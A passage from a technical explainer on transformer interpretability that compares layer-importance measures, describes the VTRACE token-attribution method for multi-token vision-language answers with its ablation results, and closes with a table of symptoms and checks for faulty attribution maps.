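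Stability doesn't prove that a trace is faithful either, since a map that gave every pixel the same score would be perfectly stable but contain no information. Nishankar and colleagues slightly altered images and found that rollout's maps for ViT-B/16 changed less than any other method's. But those maps were nearly flat, and rollout scored only 0.64 in the pointing game.

### Different measures of a layer's importance

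Similar disagreements arise for whole layers. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) compared two definitions of an important layer. One is necessity, the increase in loss (prediction error) when the model passes the layer's input on unchanged. The other is plasticity, how much the layer's weights change when the model learns a new task.

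In every Transformer tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the ranking of layers by how necessary they were was negatively correlated with their ranking by how much they changed during fine-tuning. Early layers were the most necessary, and late layers changed the most. The correlation was close to zero in the two largest models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and mostly positive in Mamba-style models, which process text with a recurrent state instead of attention.

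The first layer alone doesn't explain the pattern. It was by far the most necessary layer in many Transformers, but leaving it out weakened the negative correlation but didn't eliminate it. The pattern also didn't depend on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. The main experiment used LoRA, and retraining all the weights of 13 models gave correlations with the same signs.

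Gradient-based measures mostly agreed with necessity in the Transformers, so gradients, bypassing and weight updates don't measure three separate kinds of importance. The length of a layer's activations agreed more with plasticity than with necessity. The layers with the largest vectors, which a magnitude-based trace emphasizes, are therefore often not the ones whose removal does the most damage. This may be partly because hidden states grow with depth in pre-norm models, which makes late vectors long whether or not the model depends on them.

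Abbes and colleagues' results show that the test has to match the claim. For checking whether a layer carries information the model needs, the results favor bypassing the layer over measuring how much it changes in training. They rank layers, not tokens, so they don't show that a token trace based on vector length is wrong.

### Answers with more than one token

A written answer has no single logit to explain. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, studied models that receive an image and a question and write out their reasoning before the answer. They generated each response once and kept it fixed for every method and intervention. The target score is the typical probability that the model gives to the tokens of this response:

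score = exp( (1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | input, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here y₁ to yₙ are the response's tokens. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √0.36 = 0.6. Averaging the logarithms keeps long responses from scoring low just because they are long.

A fixed response makes the comparison fair but can hide the image's effect. If the reasoning already states that the sign is red, the model can predict the final answer "red" from that text, even when the image is blurred. Scoring the reasoning and the final answer separately would make this easier to notice.

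Their method, VTRACE, projects each token's transformed vector onto the output of the attention block that reads it. It first subtracts the average vector for tokens of the same kind, image or text. It averages the positive results over layers and scales them to get one matrix W of direct contributions, then adds up the routes of every length:

R = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

The scores in W include neither the skip connection nor the feed-forward block. Averaging over layers also loses their order, so R can include a route that passes through a late layer before an early one. Information cannot travel that way in a fixed response, because the hidden states of later layers never feed back into earlier ones.

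To test the scores, Yuan and colleagues removed tokens in order from highest score to lowest, blurring image regions and replacing question tokens with padding. In a second run, they restored the tokens in the same order. On Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE did better than seven other methods on all six benchmarks. The table shows the results when one part of VTRACE is left out. Higher values are better for restoring tokens, and lower values are better for removing them.

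| Version | Image only, restoring | Image only, removing | Image and text, restoring | Image and text, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Averages not subtracted | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Direct contributions only | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Image and text not rebalanced | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Most of the gain comes from indirect routes. Counting only direct contributions assigns 22% of a generated token's credit to the token just before it and 58% to the previous 20 tokens. Counting all routes lowers these figures to 5% and 25%, and raises the image's share of the credit for the answer from 0.7% to 8.5%.

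Adding up routes favors early tokens, as it does in rollout. The improvement in the deletion test suggests that at least some of the additional credit they receive is justified. But the comparison has no random or position baseline, so we can't tell how well a method that simply favored early text or central image regions would do.

A random baseline would also help show how much smoothing the curves improves the results. Once the score has fallen during removal, the smoothed curve can't rise again, and once it has risen during restoring, the curve can't fall. Chance drops and gains therefore count permanently in a method's favor, which would improve even a random ranking's results.

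The rebalancing step in the last row measures how far the response's probability falls when padding replaces the image, the question or both, then scales the image scores to match. The joint test also replaces question tokens with padding, so this step is tuned on something close to the test. But rebalancing accounts for only a small part of VTRACE's lead and doesn't change the ranking within the image.

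### Symptoms and likely causes

Some faults are visible in a trace's scores before any intervention. In the sentence "The pictures of some hat [were/is] scaring Marcus", replacing "pictures" removed almost all of a fine-tuned BERT's confidence in "were". *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports that attention-based scores nevertheless put most of their weight on the classification token. Running a trace on a few unrelated prompts and on two opposite targets can quickly reveal such patterns.

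| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly diagonal map, with each position drawing on itself | The token's own vector on the skip path is much longer than what attention adds. This can be correct for a single layer. | Rank the other tokens separately and compare them with value zeroing. In later layers, divide the skip path's mixture among its source tokens. |
| Nearly uniform map | Rollout with equal mixing has compounded over many layers. | Use measured skip shares and compare the rows for different output positions. |
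| Scores follow position | Direct contributions favor recent tokens, while adding up all routes favors early ones. | Compare with both position baselines, and move the relevant sentence within the prompt. |
| One token dominates every prompt | The score uses attention weights or hidden-state lengths, and the token is an attention sink or a special token. | Measure the transformed vector's length, then zero its value vector. |
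| Identical scores for opposite classes | The score doesn't depend on the target, as with rollout, vector lengths and ALTI. | Project the contributions onto the difference between the two class logits. |
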